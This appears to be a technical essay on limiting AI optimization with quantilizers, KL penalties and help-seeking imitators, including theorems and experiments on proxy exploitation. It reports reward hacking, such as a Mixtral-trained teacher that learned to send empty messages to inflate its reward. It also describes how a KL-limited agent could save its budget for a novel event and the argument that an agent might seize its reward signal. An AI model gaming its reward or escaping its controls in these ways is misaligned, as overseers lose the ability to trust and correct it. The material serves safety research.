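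Now suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. Random play causes this 1 time in 64. Quantilizing the pair makes it 8 times as likely, the usual factor of 1/q, while quantilizing each round makes it 64 times as likely. Quantilizing each round scores slightly better but gives a much weaker guarantee against harm.

The difference in the guarantee disappears if costs add up over the rounds and each round's cost depends only on what the player does in that round. The expected cost of each round is then at most k/q, where k is the average human cost of one round, so the expected total over T rounds is at most Tk/q. This is 1/q times the average total for people over T rounds.

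Crashes on separate delivery trips roughly fit this assumption. If drivers crash once in 100,000 trips, they cause 0.1 crashes on average in 10,000 trips. A system that quantilizes each trip with q = 0.1 causes at most 1 crash on average in the same number of trips. This limit rises with the number of trips, but it is always ten times the drivers' average.

Taylor's example of harm from a combination of steps is a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one Google share every minute. The base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Unknown to the designers, another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The trading AI could write the code of a hostile AI this way without making any choice more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the harms of separate choices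 simply added up, its expected harm would be at most twice the base level.

Taylor says a system quantilizing each minute separately would not do this. The example shows only that the assumption can allow a disastrous strategy. The overtime schedule is more worrying in practice, because the harmful choice scores higher on the proxy at every step and the harm builds up without any plan to cause it. Borrowing a little more money each month could go wrong in the same way.

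### Limiting visits to each state

In most long tasks, an earlier action changes the situation that the system faces later, whereas trips and trading minutes are separate games. A standard model of such tasks is the *Markov decision process*, in which a system moves among a set of states. Its current state and action determine the probability of each next state.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, extends the game against an adversary to this model. The adversary now chooses a nonnegative penalty for each state instead of a cost for each action. The penalty must average at most 1 over the states that the base policy visits. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, usually with earlier times weighted more heavily, and let Z_γ(s) be the same share for the base policy. If R(s) is the reward in state s and η again sets the scale of the hidden harm,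 the policy's guaranteed value is

Σ Z_π(s)R(s) − η × the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_γ(s).

As with a single decision, the adversary puts the whole penalty where the ratio is largest. The policy with the highest guaranteed value is called *quantilal*.

In the overtime example, let the state be the number of consecutive overtime shifts the driver has worked, with all runs of ten or more counted as one state. Suppose the designer allows the system to visit each state at most twice as often as people do, and wants as much overtime as possible. Over the long run, the best policy always assigns overtime to a driver who has worked fewer than two such shifts in a row, and otherwise tosses a coin:

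| | Human schedulers | q = 0.5 each evening | Best policy with a visit ratio of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings with overtime | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Evenings in a run of ten or more | 1 in 1,024 | nearly all | 1 in 512 |

The system gets half of the possible improvement, while the dangerous state becomes only twice as common.

There is usually no simple rule like "pick from the top fraction" for finding such a policy, because a system can't visit states in any proportions it likes. It has to pass through some of them to reach others. Kosoy therefore uses a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are the guaranteed value V and, for each state and action, the share of time the system spends in that state taking that action. The program makes V as large as possible under these conditions:

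- The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the starting probabilities plus arrivals from other states.
- The system never enters a state that the base policy never visits.
- For every state s, V is at most the average reward minus η × Z_π(s)/Z_γ(s).

The policy chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share divided by the total share for its state. If the inputs are rational numbers and the weight on later times falls by a constant factor per step, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This method computes exactly the policy that an earlier method approximated. Kosoy also showed that under these conditions the best policy can choose actions based only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random, as the overtime scheduler does.

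### Harm that depends on the history

Penalizing states one by one assumes that no harm depends on a combination of states or on how the system reached them. If the overtime model recorded only whether a driver worked overtime that evening, a ratio of 2 would allow overtime every evening, and the driver would still fall asleep even though the calculation was correct.

The remedy is to put more of the history into the state. Everitt and colleagues mention that a model with rewards for states can represent rewards for actions or for moves between states, if it has enough states. Eleven states are enough for the overtime problem. Recording every yes-or-no decision over 50 evenings takes about 10¹⁵ states, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would be far too slow. With the full history in the state, the guarantee protects against any harmful combination of decisions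 and is about as restrictive as whole-plan quantilization, which gives the same protection.

A designer who uses a small model must therefore know which features of the history could matter, but doesn't need to know which values are harmful. In the overtime example, the designer only had to suspect that consecutive shifts matter, without knowing that the tenth is the dangerous one. The linear program also requires the transition probabilities and the base policy's visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in an unfamiliar environment.

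### KL divergence adds up

When density ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so the KL divergence over a whole task is the sum of each step's average divergence in the situations that the new system reaches. If each of fifty quantilized decisions doubles the probability of the action the system takes, the total is 34.7 nats, which corresponds to the same ratio of 10¹⁵ that multiplying gives.

A fixed total budget leaves less for each step as the task gets longer. Take a budget of log 20, or 3.0 nats, and steps with two options that people choose equally often. If the system spreads the budget evenly, it can choose the better option this often:

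| Steps | Budget per step, in nats | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 50.1% |

For long tasks, the number of extra good choices grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the improvement per step shrinks towards zero. To keep choosing the better option 54% of the time, the system needs a total budget proportional to the length of the task.

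But the system doesn't have to spread its budget evenly. It could copy people for 999 steps and use all 3 nats on the remaining one, which is enough to guarantee an action that people take 1 time in 20. An agent that runs for a long time will also meet situations unlike any before. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that any simple event of this kind can let a KL-limited agent depart from the trusted behaviour.

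If the cap applies to each step instead, the total divergence can grow with the number of steps. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language models that act over many turns, bounds the divergence for a turn by the maximum number of tokens times the cap per token. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, under which a divergence of K nats can change the probability of any event by at most √(K/2). With a cap of 0.001 nats per token, one token can change a probability by at most 2.2 percentage points. After 2,000 tokens the limit is 100 points, which allows any change.

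Where the developer measures the divergence also matters. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same inequality to the rate of unsafe answers. An average divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change in that rate to 10 percentage points, but only for the prompts and context used in the measurement. A small divergence on training prompts that include safety instructions doesn't limit what the model does in ordinary chat without those instructions.

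Long tasks create this problem by themselves, because a changed policy gradually moves into situations that the old one rarely reached. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) bounds the resulting error when a developer predicts a new policy's performance from the old policy's experience. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps and with the square root of the average divergence per step, so a task ten times as long needs a divergence about 10,000 times smaller to keep the same bound. Actual errors may be far smaller than the bound.

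### Tests on multi-step tasks

Penalizing changes in visit frequencies has worked better in experiments than penalizing changes in the choice of action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared the two in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. They used the frequencies of state-action pairs and trained a second network to estimate how far these had moved from the base policy's. Systems trained with this penalty did better on the true reward in all four settings than those trained with the usual action penalty. In some settings, hardly any strength of the action penalty both prevented exploitation of the proxy and allowed a worthwhile improvement. A chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to its strength than a KL penalty, and often did better. It limits the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequencies to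 the base policy's, whereas Kosoy's guarantee depends on the largest ratio.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a less encouraging test in four small grid worlds. The researchers trained three policies for each world: a safe one, one that exploited errors in the observed reward, and one that pursued the true reward. They looked for a penalty strength that would rank the third policy above the other two. With one way of choosing actions, a suitable strength existed in all ten runs in one world and in none in the other three. With another, it existed in at most 60% of runs in any world, and in one world it never existed. A genuine improvement can take a system as far from its usual states as a harmful shortcut does, and a penalty on distance then penalizes both equally. But the test compared only three fixed policies, so a more cautious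 policy might still have improved on the safe one.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that most designs for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier AI systems. It names one exception, myopic training with approval, which rewards an agent for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's approval of it, but not for what happens later. This can stop language-model agents from learning to exploit the reward through a series of steps, because training no longer rewards a step for setting up a later one. A naive version may leave the agent unable to plan ahead. The method also wouldn't fix the overtime schedule by itself, since every extra shift brings in deliveries the same evening. The overseer would have to notice how many shifts the driver had already worked.

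## Whether the base distribution is as safe as assumed

The guaranteed limits on harm for quantilizers and best-of-n are multiples of k, the average hidden harm of the base distribution, so they are only as accurate as the designer's estimate of k. In practice, the designer would probably also draw actions from a learned imitation of people rather than from people themselves, and the imitation has its own k.

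### Harm too rare to observe

In the delivery example, k was 0.2. Suppose this figure comes from scraped cars and serious crashes, and that drivers also have a tiny chance of carrying a new virus between cities and starting an epidemic:

| Harm | Share of trips | Units of harm | Contribution to k | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped car | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 300 trips |
| Serious crash | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 300,000 trips |
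| Epidemic | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 | 3 billion trips |

The last column gives the number of trips the firm must complete without such an event to be 95% confident that the event's true rate is below the rate in the table.

Epidemics account for 1.0 of the true k of 1.2, but a firm with records of a million trips has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having seen one. It would probably estimate k at 0.2, choose q = 0.2 and expect a guaranteed true value of 7.60, but the actual guarantee would be 2.60. With the correct k, the firm would have chosen q = 0.5 and had a guarantee of 4.04.

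Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a reason to expect that very rare events may be much worse than common ones. People tolerate events with a 1 in 10 chance, and they keep the probability of most truly devastating events well below 1%. Nobody can put a similar limit on how bad a one-in-a-billion event might be. If people never take some action, their reason for avoiding it may be arbitrarily strong.

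Designers therefore can't simply measure k and have to argue from causes, such as what a driver can do and what would stop a driver from doing it. Records also cover only the conditions in which people made them. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion, worries that people, and so imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. An AI that does new things could create them.

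### Whether there is any spread to select from

A quantilizer is useful only if its base distribution contains actions better than a typical one. Designers often suggest training a model to predict what a person would do and using its predictions as the base distribution. Critics object that this fails whether or not the model is accurate.

Suppose a person is so predictable that an accurate model gives 99.9% of the probability to one action. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make the remaining actions at most ten times as likely, so it still takes the usual action at least 99% of the time. It is about as safe as the person and hardly more useful. To avoid the usual action completely, it would need a q of 0.001 or less.

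Suppose an inaccurate model assigns 1% of the probability to actions the person would never take. If those actions score highest on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose only from them.

One reply is that people often pass over a plan because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it bad. A designer could therefore have the model predict what the person would do from many slightly different starting points, for example with the options reordered, a random word in mind or the room slightly warmer. Even a perfect model would then predict a range of actions. Some of these changes would make decisions worse, since someone in a warmer room may leave behind a jacket they need. The designer would have to choose changes that suit the task, and k would have to include the harm they cause. This seems a reasonable answer to the problem of the accurate model, but it doesn't address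 the errors of an inaccurate one.

### How the errors of an imitation multiply

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, considers a base distribution from a language model trained on human text and prompted to write as a good person who wants to do the task. The model might instead write as someone who mistakenly thinks they are good. As q gets smaller, selection reaches less likely authors, and the post suggests one could be a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human biologist. A reader replied that the statistical cost of selection probably matters less than flaws in the distribution the model learned.

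Density ratios put the two problems on the same scale. Let τ be the distribution of the trusted people's actions, β the imitation's and π the quantilizer's. For any action that people sometimes take,

π(a)/τ(a) = [π(a)/β(a)] × [β(a)/τ(a)].

The quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as the imitation does. If the imitation never makes an action more than c times as likely as people do, the quantilizer makes any action at most c/q times as likely as people do. If people's expected harm is k, the quantilizer's is then at most ck/q.

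For example, suppose people release a dangerous design once in 100 million attempts and the imitation does so once in 100,000, so that c is at least 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could then release a dangerous design once in 1,000 attempts if it used the imitation, but at most once in a million if it used the people's own distribution. In this example, the error in the imitation raises the risk by a factor of 1,000, more than the selection, which raises it by at most 100.

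The same multiplication applies when a developer trains a model in stages and measures each stage only against the one before. Five stages that each cap the density ratio at 10 could together make an action 100,000 times as likely.

### Why training doesn't limit the overstatement

Ordinary imitation training puts no limit on c. *Behavioural cloning*, which *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) describes as a popular method for training robots, maximizes the average log probability that the model gives to the expert's recorded actions. This is equivalent to minimizing

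KL(τ‖β) = Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/β(a)).

The sum weights each action by how often people take it, so an action they never take has a weight of zero. Overstating the probability of such an action increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for other actions. If the model gives a total probability of 0.001 to actions people never take and scales down the rest in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.001 nats, although c is infinite. A perfect model would typically assign a record of 1,000 human actions only about 2.7 times as much probability as this model does. Yet a quantilizer that uses this model with q = 0.001 might choose only actions that people never take.

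Other training methods have their own weaknesses. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* discusses training an imitator to produce work that a second model can't distinguish from a human's. The second model can easily detect that people solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator doesn't, but it may miss hidden messages in the imitator's drawings of cats. Training on log probability avoids the hidden messages, but makes it hard to tell whether the model is bad in absolute terms, because a low score might only mean that people are unpredictable.

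An imitation can also be worse than people at tasks they do well. In an example from *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do, so the distribution it learns by imitating people rarely produces a solution. A quantilizer using that distribution will rarely solve a puzzle unless q is very small, which makes the guarantee weak even though people find the task easy.

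The post proposes training with a penalty on the logarithm of the largest density ratio, estimated from samples. This could help keep a system close to a model with known probabilities, but it would be much harder to keep an imitation close to people this way, because the probabilities behind people's actions are unknown. Samples also miss rare actions. For example, 10,000 draws have only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million action.

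### Two small divergences and an infinite one

The problem is worse for systems that use a KL penalty. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay close to a model that imitates people without staying close to how those people behave.

Suppose trusted people never press a button, while the imitation and the new system each press it with probability 0.001. The system's divergence from the imitation, KL(π‖β), is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitation, KL(τ‖β), is about 0.001 nats. But the system's divergence from the people, KL(π‖τ), is infinite, because the system sometimes does something they never do. The same construction works however small the developer requires the first two divergences to be.

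The paper's main theorem suggests that better models won't be enough to make imitation safe in new situations, even if they make fewer such errors and reason perfectly.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for simple plans

The theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could be generating the people's actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so the imitator favours simple explanations. The imitator raises the weight of programs that predict the people's actions well, and it makes its own predictions by taking a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

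Let E be an event that has never happened before and has just happened now. The proof shows that the imitator gives a certain probability to a plan that nearly maximizes the proxy from now on:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection. Write a modified version that acts in the same way until E happens and then follows the near-optimal plan.
2. The modification takes some number of extra bits, Δ. They describe E, the proxy and how good the plan must be, plus a fixed amount of code for finding the plan. The modified program therefore starts with at least 1/2^Δ of the original's weight.
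3. E has never happened before, so the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can change their relative weights.
4. This is true of every program in the collection, so the modified versions together have at least 1/2^Δ of the total weight. The imitator must make each course of action at least 1/2^Δ times as likely as the near-optimal plan does.
5. The plan's density ratio relative to the imitator is therefore at most 2^Δ, and its KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

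The limit applies to the rest of the agent's life, however long. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the plan uses at most 69 nats. An agent with a budget of 0.0001 nats per action would have enough for the plan over a million actions if it saved the budget until E occurred.

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because simple events occur in it and stop being new, so the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even after a long time, reaching a particular time step can be a simple new event, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. Cohen and his coauthors compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

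The theorem doesn't prove that the plan is harmful. The paper argues separately that a capable agent might get the most reward by seizing control of the reward signal and preventing people from taking it back. The theorem also doesn't show that a real agent would find the plan, and no computer can run the ideal imitator exactly.

A cap on the density ratio of a whole course of action gives more protection than a KL budget. If the imitator gives the 100-bit plan the minimum probability, about 1 in 10³⁰, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to at most 1 in 10²⁸. But a system that quantilizes each action separately can raise the probability by a factor of up to 100 each time, so it could offset the 100 bits in 16 actions.

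Limiting *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability has moved, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. The paper proves that an agent under such a limit makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the proxy, even when the base policy is the trusted people's own policy. A limit of one percentage point would let the agent raise the probability of a catastrophic action from one in a million to about 1%.

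### A teacher that learns to say nothing

The researchers looked for this effect in practice using Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model released in 2023. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

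Each agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation for its total KL divergence from Mixtral. The researchers raised the budget gradually over the first half of the 6 million training steps. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it hadn't learned to earn much reward.

The agents learned to send empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a quick exchange of them added up to a good total. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to start this pattern, after which Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages and continuing used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent,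 but it still used most of the budget trying.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared the teachers' behaviour in pairs of conversations:

| Less optimized teacher | More optimized teacher | Less optimized judged better | Less optimized judged more complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral | 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent | 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

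The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total divergence budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty messages remained about as common for the 10-nat agent and became more common for the 20-nat agent. A small divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a long conversation will look normal.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that Mixtral does in only one of every 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but it is a guess because they didn't count such conversations.

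The experiment supports the part of the argument about simplicity, because it shows that an agent can push a real language model into simple, unhuman behaviour for a modest penalty, incurred mostly at the start. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, so the experiment didn't test whether near-optimal plans are simple in general. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The harm was mild, since at worst the teacher was rude to the student.

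### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, the paper proposes replacing the Bayesian imitator with one that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2021. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to act with the remaining probability.

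Suppose three models of a delivery driver are still plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the main road | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Take back streets | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drive down a closed road | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the driver | | | | 0.3 |

A simple average of the models would send the car down the closed road 3% of the time. The help-seeking imitator never chooses that road on its own, because two of the models assign it zero probability.

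If one of the plausible models is exactly right, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so c is 1 for everything it does without asking. A KL budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person, and a system with a finite budget still can't do anything the person would never do.

A parameter α controls how unlikely a model can be before the imitator drops it from the plausible set. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%.

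A smaller α means more questions. Cohen and colleagues prove that if one adds up the cube of the probability of asking at every step, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator must therefore ask less and less often in the long run. But with two possible actions and the same w and α, the limit is about 5 × 10³¹, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any real system will run.

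The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent it was imitating. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients made requests in only about three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in about 4% of the steps where it had a real choice to make. The true model was among those it started with, which would hardly ever happen with a real person.

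Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely when the imitator acts and asks for help. This limit is again very loose. With the same w and α, it is useful only if the event's probability under the person is below about e^(−36 billion). The protection is much stronger for actions that the person would never take.

Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests approximating it with several models, but expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. The remedy also requires people to be available whenever the system is unsure, which will often be in unusual situations where their own judgement may be least reliable.

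The approach also limits capability. A reader commenting on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that it works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. People might happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps they wouldn't have tried. The paper accepts part of this objection and aims for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" instead of the best possible.

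### Handing over control when something new happens

In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen returned to the problem of new situations, with the agent that hands control to a mentor when its predicted value falls too low. Their proof uses the earlier theorem's reasoning to the designer's advantage. A Bayesian agent can't rule out a program in which everything is normal until a simple event E and every reward after E is a huge loss, −L. If L is large enough, this possibility alone makes the agent avoid causing E and hand over control if E happens.

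The number of steps mentors spend guiding the agent's exploration grows roughly as T^(2/3) log T over the first T steps. If each reward counts 10% less than the one before, mentors guide exploration for at most about 31% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion. The total number of handovers for safety is limited, but the limit is proportional to L. Protecting against events that take one more bit to describe requires doubling L, which doubles the limit.

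Like the ideal Bayesian imitator, this agent can't be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Because the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, it can't achieve a simple new result that its mentors can't achieve first.

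## What kind of error the proxy has

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that the proxy never underrates an action, even if the designer knows the base distribution perfectly. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. An action's *hidden effect* is its true value minus its proxy score, so hidden costs are negative and hidden benefits are positive. The designer knows only that the hidden effect averages at least −k under the base distribution.

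### Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit

In the delivery example with k = 0.2, Carey's cases give these results:

| Possible hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, no benefit | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 7.60 |
| Harm of at most 5, unlimited benefit | Maximizer | 7.00 |
| Harm of at most 10, unlimited benefit | Imitation | 4.02 |
| Unlimited harm, unlimited benefit | Imitation | 4.02 |

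If no action can do more than c of hidden harm, every strategy gets at least its expected proxy score minus c. When hidden benefits are unlimited, a quantilizer is guaranteed no more than that, because all the benefit may lie in the actions it discards. A maximizer therefore has a better guarantee than any quantilizer that discards something. Imitation loses only k, so in this example maximizing has a better guarantee than imitation only if c is below 7.98. If hidden benefits are impossible, the quantilizer keeps its guarantee of 7.60, and maximizing has a better one only if c is below 4.4.

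When harm and benefit are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. Suppose every trip on the main road has a hidden benefit of 100 and every other trip has a hidden harm of 100.4. Drivers take the main road half the time, so the average hidden effect is −0.2, just as the designer believes. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never takes the main road, so it causes a hidden harm of 100.4 on every trip. An adversary could raise the benefit to a billion and the harm to a billion plus 0.4 without changing the drivers' average. An adversary can do the same to any strategy other than exact imitation, because it takes some actions more often than people do and others less often.

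The guarantee fails because the designer knows only the balance of harm and benefit. If the designer also knew that the average harm, not counting benefits, was at most H, the original proof would still show that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most H/q. In this example H is 50.2, so the limit is 100.4. The quantilizer could still lose every hidden benefit that people bring about without knowing it.

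Carey thinks harm and benefit should be modeled as unlimited when an AI has a fully general, autonomous task, because its actions could have enormous effects far into the future. In that case imitation is the safe choice, but it can only produce a system that works faster than people, not one that thinks better. Quantilizing suits a task where a modest improvement on people is enough and where people have put everything important into either the objective or their demonstrations. It also requires that the AI not make huge unnoticed benefits rarer. Carey leaves open whether any really important task meets these conditions.

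### When extreme errors are common

An average also doesn't show how large the rare errors are, which matters a great deal for systems with a KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso treat the proxy score as true value plus an error, which is the hidden effect with its sign reversed. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

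"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This policy matches the base policy except that it raises the chance of a score above some huge threshold t to m/t. Those rare scores alone contribute at least m to the average. If P is the base policy's chance of a score above t, the KL divergence is at most about (m/t) log(1/P). With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

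For example, compare a heavy tail, where a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it does so with probability e^(−t). Setting m to 10 gives:

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | Largest possible gain in true value, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.55σ | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.07σ | 10.0 |
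| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 0.008σ | 10.0 |

The average score rises by 15 in every row with the heavy tail and by 10 with the exponential tail. The column for true value uses Mroueh's square-root limit and assumes that true value is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. In the last row, the proxy has risen tenfold while true value has hardly changed.

The same construction works for language models, since a model can raise the probability of each complete text according to its reward. A model that writes texts of limited length can't have a truly heavy-tailed reward, because it can produce only finitely many texts. But the result is still a good approximation if the largest rewards are big enough.

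This theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think when a developer subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, the reward and the divergence will probably both grow, which could let true value grow too. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL divergence. Once the average reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it gains more by giving up some quality to do this than by giving up some exploits.

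A developer can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but the cap may introduce its own error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

### Light-tailed, independent errors

If the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit. With penalty weight λ, the KL-penalized solution reweights actions by e^(U/λ), where the proxy score U is true value V plus error X. This factor equals e^(V/λ) × e^(X/λ), so when V and X are independent, selecting for high error doesn't interfere with selecting for high true value.

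Suppose true value V and error X have independent normal distributions with variances of 1 and 0.75. The penalized solution raises average true value by 1/λ and average error by 0.75/λ, so lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 increases the first gain from 1 to 10. The proxy overstates the gain in true value by the same proportion at every λ. But average true value keeps rising as λ falls, so a developer who cares only about that average has no reason to stop lowering λ.

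*Catastrophic Goodhart* states this theorem for all light-tailed errors with unbounded true value, but an exactly exponential tail is an exception. If errors exceed x with probability e^(−x/b), the penalized objective has no maximum once λ falls to b, because a policy can increase the objective without limit by raising the error alone. In the normal example, the gain in true value would level off at 1/b.

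### What a very selective quantilizer gains

The paper proves parallel results for a system that samples from the base distribution and accepts only draws that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer or a sampling satisficer does. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted draws grows without limit if true value is unbounded and the independent error has a tail lighter than any exponential. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value, the average returns to that of the base distribution.

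Suppose one action has a true value of 0 and another has a true value of 1. To score at least t, the first needs an error of at least t and the second an error of at least t − 1. If errors are normally distributed and t is large, the second action is far more likely to reach that score, so a high score is strong evidence of high true value. If errors are heavy-tailed, the two actions are almost equally likely to reach it, so an extremely high score is very weak evidence of high true value.

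In the next table, true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. Both this error and the normal error have a variance of 0.75.

| q | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.03 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
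| 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.000001 | 3.7 | 0.03 |

At q = 0.1, the two kinds of error give nearly the same result, so an experiment with mild selection wouldn't distinguish them. With heavy-tailed errors, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 loses most of the quantilizer's gain and weakens its guarantee a hundredfold, so a moderate q is best even for a designer who doesn't care about safety.

"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means that optimization ends up useless, not that it makes things worse than the base policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart's law. Under a strong one, optimizing the proxy harms the true goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal.

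### Measurements and the doubt about independence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also measured the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but one outlier left the result ambiguous.

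Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of answers would take 13.4 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas a heavy-tailed reward could allow a large increase for few nats.

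These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the researchers measured rewards, not errors. They also searched only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both models are now old.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. If errors were light-tailed and independent, heavy optimization should never make answers worse, but earlier experiments with learned rewards found that it did. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on true value. For example, features that earn undeserved reward might also make an answer worse. They acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

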